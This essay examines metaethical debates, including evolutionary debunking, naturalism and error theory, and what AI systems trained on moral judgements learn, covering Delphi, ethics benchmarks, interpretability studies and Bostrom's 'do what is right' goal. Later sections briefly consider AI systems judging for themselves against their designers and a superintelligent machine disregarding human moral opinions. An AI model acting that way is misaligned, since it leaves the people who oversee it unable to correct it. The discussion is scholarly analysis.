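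A sceptic will object that this assumes burning cats is wrong. The sceptic will ask us to imagine instead that the hoodlums burn the cat and that nothing is wrong. You would still have had the same thought. The naturalist can reply that physicists make assumptions too. If we set aside everything we believe about particles, a trail of vapour is no evidence of a proton. I think this is a fair reply to the demand that we assume nothing. But physicists can test their background beliefs about particles in many other ways, and it is less clear how to test the belief that cruelty is wrong.

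### Evolution and unreliability

In 2006 Richard Joyce argued that evolution explains why we have moral beliefs whether or not they are true. Moral beliefs would then be like a belief based on a stopped clock. If you read twenty past three on a clock and then learn that it stopped last week, it may still be twenty past three, but you no longer have any reason to think so. Joyce's argument is a version of the argument from unreliability, which also appears in his 2024 book. Sterelny and Fraser mention other conclusions drawn from the same biology, namely that moral judgements are false, that they are probably false, and that they are unjustified only if we take them to be about objective facts.

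*A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (Street, 2006) argues against realists, who think some evaluative truths hold independently of all our evaluative attitudes. Street's main premise is that natural selection has greatly influenced what people value. People almost everywhere think they have a reason to survive, owe more to their own children than to strangers, and should repay kindness. They might have thought instead that they owe more to strangers, or that kindness calls for harm in return, but creatures with such values would have left few descendants.

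Street thinks our ancestors inherited simple tendencies to feel that something was "called for", rather than beliefs about obligation. Chimpanzees may have these tendencies too. Culture and rational reflection have since shaped our judgements as well. She admits that her account of how this happened is speculative, and she makes her argument conditional on it.

The realist then has to say how the evolutionary influences are related to the independent truths. If they are unrelated, it would be a remarkable coincidence if evolution had led us to those truths. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat (quoted in University of Notre Dame course material). If they are related, presumably our ancestors survived better because they could recognise evaluative truths. Street thinks this is a poor scientific explanation, because parents who felt moved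 to feed their children left more descendants, and adding that they really ought to have fed them explains nothing more. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, defends the realist's account, arguing that the main objections to it are flawed.

Street rejects realism. If evaluative truths depend on our attitudes, evolution could influence those truths by shaping the attitudes, and there is no coincidence to explain. But a Harvard University handout points out that her argument supports only the conclusion that either realism is false or we have little evaluative knowledge, and a sufficiently pessimistic realist could accept that.

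According to *Debunking Debunking's Debunkers*, Katia Vavova objects that the argument would lead to scepticism about everything. We can't show that our eyes are reliable without using perception, so if we aren't entitled to rely on moral judgements to defend moral judgement, it seems we aren't entitled to rely on perception to defend perception either. But to explain why good eyesight helped our ancestors survive, we have to mention the cliffs and predators they saw. We don't seem to need to mention moral facts to explain why they fed their children, unless we have already identified those facts with something else in the explanation.

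### Choosing the identification

A naturalist might say that wrongness is the property of hurting people against their will. Our ancestors did better if they noticed when somebody was doing this and could discourage it. If so, it would be no coincidence that natural selection made us sensitive to wrongness, and wrongness would often help explain why we judge an act to be wrong.

But a rival could identify wrongness with reducing the number of one's own descendants. Our evaluative tendencies seem to be connected with that property too, since they spread through their effects on reproduction. Hardly anyone would accept this identification, because it implies that choosing to have no children is wrong and that robbing strangers to raise a larger family is not. These objections are moral judgements, though, and the debunker has asked what entitles us to trust such judgements. We may learn from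 biology which properties our judgements respond to, but not which of those properties is wrongness. Street thinks that naturalists remain vulnerable to her dilemma if their theories are genuinely realist.

A naturalist could avoid relying on particular moral judgements by appealing to a theory of reference. On Boyd's theory, we could identify wrongness by studying what regulates people's use of "wrong". On Jackson's theory, the principles that define "wrong" can't all be mistaken if any acts are wrong. Both theories make it unlikely that evolution has left us badly mistaken about wrongness, because what "wrong" refers to depends on practices that evolution helped to shape.

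The drawback of this security is that it allows different species to have different moral facts. Intelligent creatures that evolved from cuckoos, which lay their eggs in other birds' nests, might use a word to blame and punish as we use "wrong", but never apply it to parents who abandon their young. This is Moral Twin Earth again, with an evolutionary explanation of why the two species apply their words differently. On Boyd's theory, both species' judgements could be true. A naturalist who wants one set of moral facts for both must therefore show more than that each species has learned its own pattern.

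The debunking arguments raise the possibility that some of a learner's labels are false. If even one of her ten labels is false, the correct sorting isn't among the 64 that fit them. She could discard the labels she suspects most, perhaps those that favour relatives over strangers, but each one she discards doubles the number of sortings that fit, so discarding three leaves 512. She also needs a reason to suspect those three, and checking the labels against one another won't reveal a bias that they all share. The girl who doubts her grandfather can find out whether people who eat his mushrooms fall ill. Someone who doubts her moral upbringing can also study the effects of the acts she was taught to condemn, but she can't use those effects to test whether the acts are wrong unless she knows which effects matter morally.

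## What machines trained on moral judgements learn

Suppose a company pays people to read a million short descriptions of acts and label each act "wrong" or "not wrong". It trains a computer system on most of these labels, and the system's own labels then match the labellers' for 95% of the descriptions it wasn't trained on. What the system has learned depends on whether the labellers' labels are true.

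Error theorists will say that a machine trained on moral judgements has learned about people. It can predict which acts people call wrong, so it must respond to the natural features that prompt those judgements, such as pain or a broken promise. If "Stealing is not wrong" is true, as many error theorists think, a system that always answered "not wrong" would never make a moral mistake, although it would often disagree with the labellers.

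Naturalists can say that the system has learned moral facts, provided the labellers are mostly right. If wrongness is the property of hurting people against their will, a system that responds to that property detects wrongness, as a thermometer detects heat without a theory of heat. On Boyd's theory, the system might do better than the labellers, because it could pick up the property that regulates their use of "wrong" and ignore their individual mistakes. Jackson's theory supports a weaker claim, because the principles that define "wrong" also connect it with blame and with what people do, and training only on verdicts covers only some of those principles.

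For a non-naturalist, the system may have learned only which cases moral terms apply to. It might classify every assault correctly without grasping that the victim's pain counts against the assault. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, describe a similar failure in somebody who gives money to Doctors Without Borders because most doctors have brown eyes. Non-cognitivists will say that the system makes no moral judgements unless it has something like approval and disapproval.

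All these views predict the 95% agreement. Each allows that people's moral judgements depend in a fairly regular way on the natural features of acts, and a system needs only that regularity to agree with people.

### A microscope or a weather forecast

Frank and Klincewicz (2016), in *Metaethics in Context of Engineering Ethical and Moral Systems*, compare two things a moral machine might be. Someone who believes in mind-independent moral properties can hope that it would work like a microscope. Microscopes let doctors see previously invisible organisms and test hypotheses about infection, and a machine might similarly detect moral properties that people miss. If those properties have effects, as Sturgeon thinks, the machine could pick up effects that people aren't sensitive enough to notice. It might also be free of distortions such as scope insensitivity, people's tendency to feel less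 for each victim as the number of victims grows.

An antirealist thinks there is nothing for such a microscope to show. On this view, the machine can only simulate people making moral judgements, as a forecasting model simulates the weather, and a faithful simulation would reproduce our flaws. Frank and Klincewicz point out that the aim of simulating moral judgement is compatible with every metaethical view, because people make moral judgements whether or not the judgements are true. They thought a moral microscope was far beyond what engineers could build in 2016.

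They also ask how anyone could check that the microscope worked. We could only compare its outputs with our other values, principles and judgements about cases. Early users of real microscopes could start with objects large enough to see unaided, and later researchers could grow the organisms they saw and test whether these made animals ill. A moral microscope might pass the first kind of test by classing the burning of people for light as wrong. But if it then classed keeping pets as wrong, we would have no second instrument to show whether this was a discovery or a malfunction. A naturalist who had already identified wrongness with some natural property could check the machine by measuring that property, but then the machine could not have helped with the identification.

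### From a small network to Delphi

In 2006 the philosopher Marcello Guarini trained small neural networks, programs that adjust their internal connections to fit examples, on short descriptions of people killing others or letting them die, each labelled "acceptable" or "unacceptable". He was testing Jonathan Dancy's suggestion that people could learn to judge cases without moral principles. He concluded that a network could do some of this without using explicit principles, but that principles best explain how people reclassify a case they have already judged.

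Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released a much larger collection in 2020, the ETHICS dataset, with more than 130,000 examples grouped under justice, duty, virtue, wellbeing and commonsense morality. The researchers looked for cases on which labellers largely agreed, so a high score mostly shows that a system matches people's judgements in uncontroversial cases.

Liwei Jiang and colleagues used part of ETHICS to train Delphi, a system that answers questions about everyday conduct. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) reports that they took the 1.7 million training judgements unchanged from existing collections labelled by crowdworkers, and that human judges accepted more than 90% of Delphi's answers. They published a journal version in 2025.

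*A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), a reply to the Delphi paper, objects that many of these judgements aren't moral. Asked about drinking soy milk despite a soy allergy, Delphi answered "It's bad", which sounds like medical advice. Asked about drinking coffee as a Mormon, it answered "you shouldn't". A devout Mormon might say this to endorse the rule against coffee, while an outsider might say it only to report the rule. Delphi's training didn't separate these uses from each other or from the kind of claim that error theorists find in moral judgements, which in this case would be that a Mormon has a reason to avoid coffee regardless of what she wants.

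Delphi's success bears on Roberts's doubt that an outsider could learn to apply evaluative words without engaging with the insiders' evaluations. Delphi predicts many of our verdicts, though it presumably doesn't share our feelings. But its developers started from a language model trained on a vast amount of human writing, in which people constantly praise, blame and explain themselves, so it isn't the outsider Roberts had in mind. Its success suggests that a learner can predict our judgements without sharing our feelings, but not that it could do so from bare descriptions of acts.

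### Competence and consistency

Researchers now mostly study general language models, which learn to predict text and can discuss moral questions without special moral training. Many doubt that acceptable answers show much. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) credits Haas and colleagues with distinguishing moral performance from moral competence. A model performs well if its answers are acceptable, but it is competent only if it gives them for morally appropriate reasons. A model that performs well might only be imitating the surface of moral reasoning, without any stable commitments, which Haas and colleagues call the facsimile problem.

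One way to test a model's moral competence is to ask it which features of a situation matter morally. In a 2025 study that the same paper cites, Kilov and colleagues scored how well models identified, weighed and combined such features, using ethicists' answers as the standard. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) instead tests whether eight models respond consistently when researchers alter cases, using 1,000 short cases. For every model, the alterations significantly changed the number of features it listed, but the paper's assessment of the models' competence is still optimistic.

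Error theorists can accept any of these results. They can treat the ethicists' answers as more labels, from people with more training. Testing for consistency also depends on moral judgements, because researchers have to decide which changes to a case should make no difference. A victim's name plainly shouldn't matter. Most people think it should matter whether the victim is a stranger or the agent's sister, but a strict utilitarian would disagree. A model could also apply "tapu" with perfect consistency even if nothing is tapu.

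*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) says that if moral competence requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others, current models lack it. It also notes that a model can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives rather than one stable standpoint. A model trained on the writings of both Earth and Moral Twin Earth would probably do the same. It could predict both peoples' verdicts on the surgeon without having learned whether those verdicts contradict each other.

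### Looking inside the models

A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, revised layer by layer, and researchers can look for moral categories in these internal states. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) studied 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They used a psychological theory that sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. They found a direction for care, for example, by taking the average internal state for scenarios about care and subtracting the average for scenarios about other concerns or mere social norms.

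They then gave the models Reddit posts that people had sorted by moral concern, and found that the directions separated the posts in line with the human labels. Adding a direction to a model's internal state also shifted its moral answers predictably. The basic structure appeared before developers tuned the models to follow instructions. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) reports that, in models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, probes (simple classifiers that read a model's internal states) recognised 15 kinds of dilemma between two moral concerns with a mean accuracy of 94.2%.

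Yu and colleagues think their results support pluralist theories of morality over theories that reduce it to harm. This is plausible if the theories are about psychology, since the results show that people write differently about loyalty and care, and that a model can learn the difference from text. But a utilitarian can agree that people have several kinds of moral concern and still hold that only happiness matters.

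Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, asked whether models have separate mechanisms for moral judgement. They wrote pairs of phrases that differ by a word or so, such as one about comforting a crying child and another about mocking her. Some pairs differed morally, some by another standard (prudence, manners, taste or evidence), and some only in how good a thing or situation was. Five annotators who didn't know the categories rated 242 pairs, of which the researchers kept 227.

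They showed the pairs to 14 models, with and without the word "morally" at the end. They had already picked out ten attention heads in each model whose output changed the model's moral answers. Attention heads are components that bring in information from earlier words. They wanted to know whether the ten heads had a special role in moral judgement.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Heads' share of the effect on moral pairs, divided by their share on pairs about other norms, with "morally" | 1.00 |
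| The same ratio without "morally" | 0.90 |
| Drop in the difference between acceptable and unacceptable ETHICS scenarios after removing the ten heads | 37 to 39% |
| The same drop after removing ten random heads | 1 to 3% |
| How often the models named the standard that the annotators had assigned | 81 to 92% |

The models use largely the same components to evaluate a theft and a rude remark, though they can distinguish the two. These components may have a broader function, because when the word "morally" was left out, they mattered just as much for phrases in which something good or bad merely happened to a person.

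Models could handle morality and etiquette in the same way even if the human writing they learned from distinguishes them, just as one adding machine can total both prices and distances. Similar handling therefore wouldn't by itself refute Joyce, who thinks people treat morality as having an authority that etiquette lacks. Liga and colleagues also found that removing the information about which standard was at stake weakened the moral preferences of seven out of eight models by 2 to 11%.

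A better experiment would ask models whether Gyges and the gladiator have a reason to follow the rules regardless of what they want. Since models learn from human writing, their answers would be some evidence about how people use moral words, and so about the error theorist's conceptual claim. The evidence would be weak, because that writing includes philosophers' arguments about these examples. Evidence about word use couldn't support or refute the ontological claim.

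*The AI Ethical Resonance Hypothesis* (2025), a speculative paper, proposes that AI systems might discover moral patterns common to many human traditions. It acknowledges that realists could interpret these patterns as moral facts, quasi-realists as shared attitudes, and constructivists as conditions of rational moral discussion. Error theorists could attribute them to the biology that people in all the traditions share. The discovery would still interest naturalists, because it would give some support to Jackson's hope that moral opinions will converge and might help identify the property that regulates the use of "wrong".

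### Scoring a machine's ethics

A benchmark is a set of test questions with a method of scoring the answers. In *Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics* (2025), LaCroix and Luccioni argue that nobody can build a benchmark for how ethical a system is. They discuss the Moral Machine Experiment, an online game that asked people whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. A manufacturer whose car matched the average answers could advertise it as more ethical than its rivals. But the answers only record what people say they want, which doesn't establish how a car ought to act.

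LaCroix and Luccioni add that an ethics benchmark presupposes moral facts that we can know, so if moral realism is false, there is nothing to score a system against. They argue that researchers can't take moral realism for granted, but they don't argue that it is false.

Their argument doesn't establish that an ethics benchmark is impossible. If there are moral facts and labellers are right about most easy cases, a test made up of easy cases measures something about ethics, even if nobody has proved that the facts exist. If moral facts depend on minds, there could also be a standard to test against, such as what an informed and impartial observer would disapprove of. But error theorists should accept that an ethics benchmark is impossible, since they think no "wrong" label is true.

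LaCroix and Luccioni consider the objection that a system can learn to tell unicorns from horses in pictures even though unicorns don't exist. They answer that the pictures exist, so the test is about something real. An error theorist can likewise say that an ethics benchmark is about something real, because it tests whether a system knows what people call wrong. But it is a mistake to present the score as a measure of how ethical the system is.

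Another argument against relying on tests of moral judgement would apply even if there were moral facts. Real situations vary so much that a system will eventually meet one unlike anything in the test, and a rare moral failure can do great harm. This is a good reason to distrust a high score, but tests of medical diagnosis have the same weakness and still measure something. A problem more distinctive of moral tests is that we can check a doubtful label only against other moral judgements.

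The same problem affects training. Developers often have people rate a model's answers and then adjust the model to earn higher ratings. Knoks and Slavkovik object that developers who use this method to make systems moral don't ask whether the ratings are a suitable standard. They also object that such a system can't justify what it does, except with the uninformative answer that it maximised its reward.

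It is also unclear why developers should start with moral values. Doing so makes sense if moral considerations matter most and a method that works for them will also work for prudence, taste or humour. But other considerations sometimes outweigh moral ones. Most people would accept the job of a lifetime even if it meant breaking a promise to help a colleague move a desk. Training a system only on which acts are morally better doesn't teach it how much a small moral fault matters when something else is at stake.

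### Learning better values than ours

Peter Railton, a naturalist, thinks machines could do more than agree with us. In the Future of Life Institute's interview *Peter Railton on Moral Learning and Metaethics in AI Systems* (2020), he says designers can't simply give machines our values, because people don't share a single set and average opinion two or three centuries ago was very different from today's. He thinks designers should instead try to make machines able to learn the most *justified* values.

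Railton's model is how children learn. Children of three or four will raise their hands before speaking if a substitute teacher tells them to, but they refuse if she tells them to jab the next child with a pencil, explaining that it would hurt the other child. Railton also notes that infants watch how adults treat third parties and use this to decide whom to learn from. He thinks children build a picture of the social world that isn't centred on themselves, because this helps them get along with others. A machine that had to cooperate with many people might develop a similar picture for the same reason.

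Railton doesn't think designers need to find the true moral theory first. Most moral theories favour impartiality, similar treatment of similar cases and arrangements from which everyone gains, so a machine can aim for these. Engineers likewise don't wait for statisticians to agree about the nature of evidence before building robots that learn about their surroundings. Railton accepts that a machine which judges for itself may disagree with us and be wrong, but he thinks a machine that only obeys would willingly obey malicious people too.

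An error theorist can accept this account of how machines might learn and dispute only the word "justified". If justified values are those that help people cooperate, a machine could discover them by observation. But the arrangements that work best for those who can bargain might exclude animals, or people too weak to offer anything in return. Railton would presumably appeal to impartiality to include them. An error theorist will then ask what makes impartiality a requirement for everyone, including those who would gain by ignoring it. Railton replies that we trust science without first demanding an answer to the parallel question about evidence.

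### Could a machine's own morality be an error?

In *Meta-ethics and AI*, Lu (2026) asks whether error theory would apply to a morality that a machine developed for itself. The paper proposes that a machine would have its own ethics if it could work out which principles to follow, intend to act on them, and revise them when it found them inconsistent. Lu thinks current language models don't meet these conditions but future systems might.

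Lu doubts that the dispute between error theorists and success theorists would carry over unchanged to machines. Mackie's points about motivation and intuition might not apply to a machine that had neither feelings nor intuitions. The usual naturalist defence grounds moral properties in human biology, psychology or social practices, so it might not fit a machine either. Lu adds that different things may count as natural for a machine, whose basic elements are data structures and algorithms.

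The last point is doubtful, because human hormones are natural and a machine can learn about them without having any. Lu's other points affect Mackie's claims about motivation and intuition more than the claim about reasons that later error theorists defend. Suppose a machine's output states that we have a reason to stop eating meat regardless of what we want. Joyce would reply that no such reason exists, whether or not the machine has feelings. If the output means only that eating less meat would reduce suffering, it may well be true, but then its "ought" doesn't imply the kind of reason Joyce rejects. Whether error theory applies to a machine's moral claims therefore depends on whether they imply such reasons, as it does with ours.

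Lu also considers what a machine might do if it accepted error theory about *human* morality. It might treat morality as a useful fiction and pursue a substitute, such as a measure of harm, with no principled way to notice when the substitute failed. A machine far more capable than we are might disregard human moral opinions and advise us to stop using moral words. Neither outcome follows from error theory alone. Ruth thinks that nothing is wrong but still supports a law against keeping tenants' deposits. A machine could likewise believe that nothing is wrong and go on protecting people, if protecting them was its goal. Its belief would matter much more if designers had written the goal in moral terms.

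### Telling a machine to do what is right

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom discusses giving a machine much more intelligent than its designers the goal of doing whatever is morally right, and leaving it to find out what that is. Designers who don't know what is right could then avoid building their own moral mistakes into the machine. Bostrom suggests that if the machine concludes that there are no suitable moral truths, it could shut itself down, or do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly, which Eliezer Yudkowsky calls our coherent extrapolated volition.

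If error theory were true and the machine had no fallback, small differences in the wording of its instructions could change which acts were open to it. "Do only what is right" would exclude every act, including shutting down, while "Do nothing wrong" would exclude none. Bostrom also considers telling the machine to choose, from the morally permissible acts, the one that humanity's extrapolated wishes favour. If "permissible" means only "not wrong", every act qualifies and the machine just follows those wishes, but if the word ascribes a positive moral status, no act qualifies. The dispute about whether error theorists must call stealing permissible would then affect what the machine did.

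A fallback doesn't remove the problem, because the machine has to decide when to use it. Although Ruth and Omar agree about what the world contains, a machine that used "right" as Ruth does would conclude there are no moral truths and switch to the fallback, while one that used it as Omar does would not. If there is no fact about which use is correct, designers have to choose one. On Boyd's theory, the machine would look for whatever regulates its designers' use of "right", so a machine built on Moral Twin Earth would pursue something else. A non-naturalist has to explain how a machine that learned the word from us could discover irreducible moral facts that we are mistaken about.

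Worley (2018), in *Aligned AI May Depend on Moral Facts*, argued that designers need moral facts because people's values conflict and a machine would otherwise have no way to decide between them. A commenter asked why we couldn't just want the machine to extrapolate our preferences in a certain way. Worley later conceded that designers need only normative assumptions, which seems right. A country needs a rule about which side of the road to drive on, even though neither side is the true one. Designers who accept error theory can choose a rule for settling conflicts because they like its results, but they can't truthfully tell the people it disadvantages that it was the morally right rule.

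Designers would also find it hard to check the machine's conclusion. If it shut itself down because it had found no moral truths, they would have to work out whether it had shown that error theory is true or had misunderstood the word "right".
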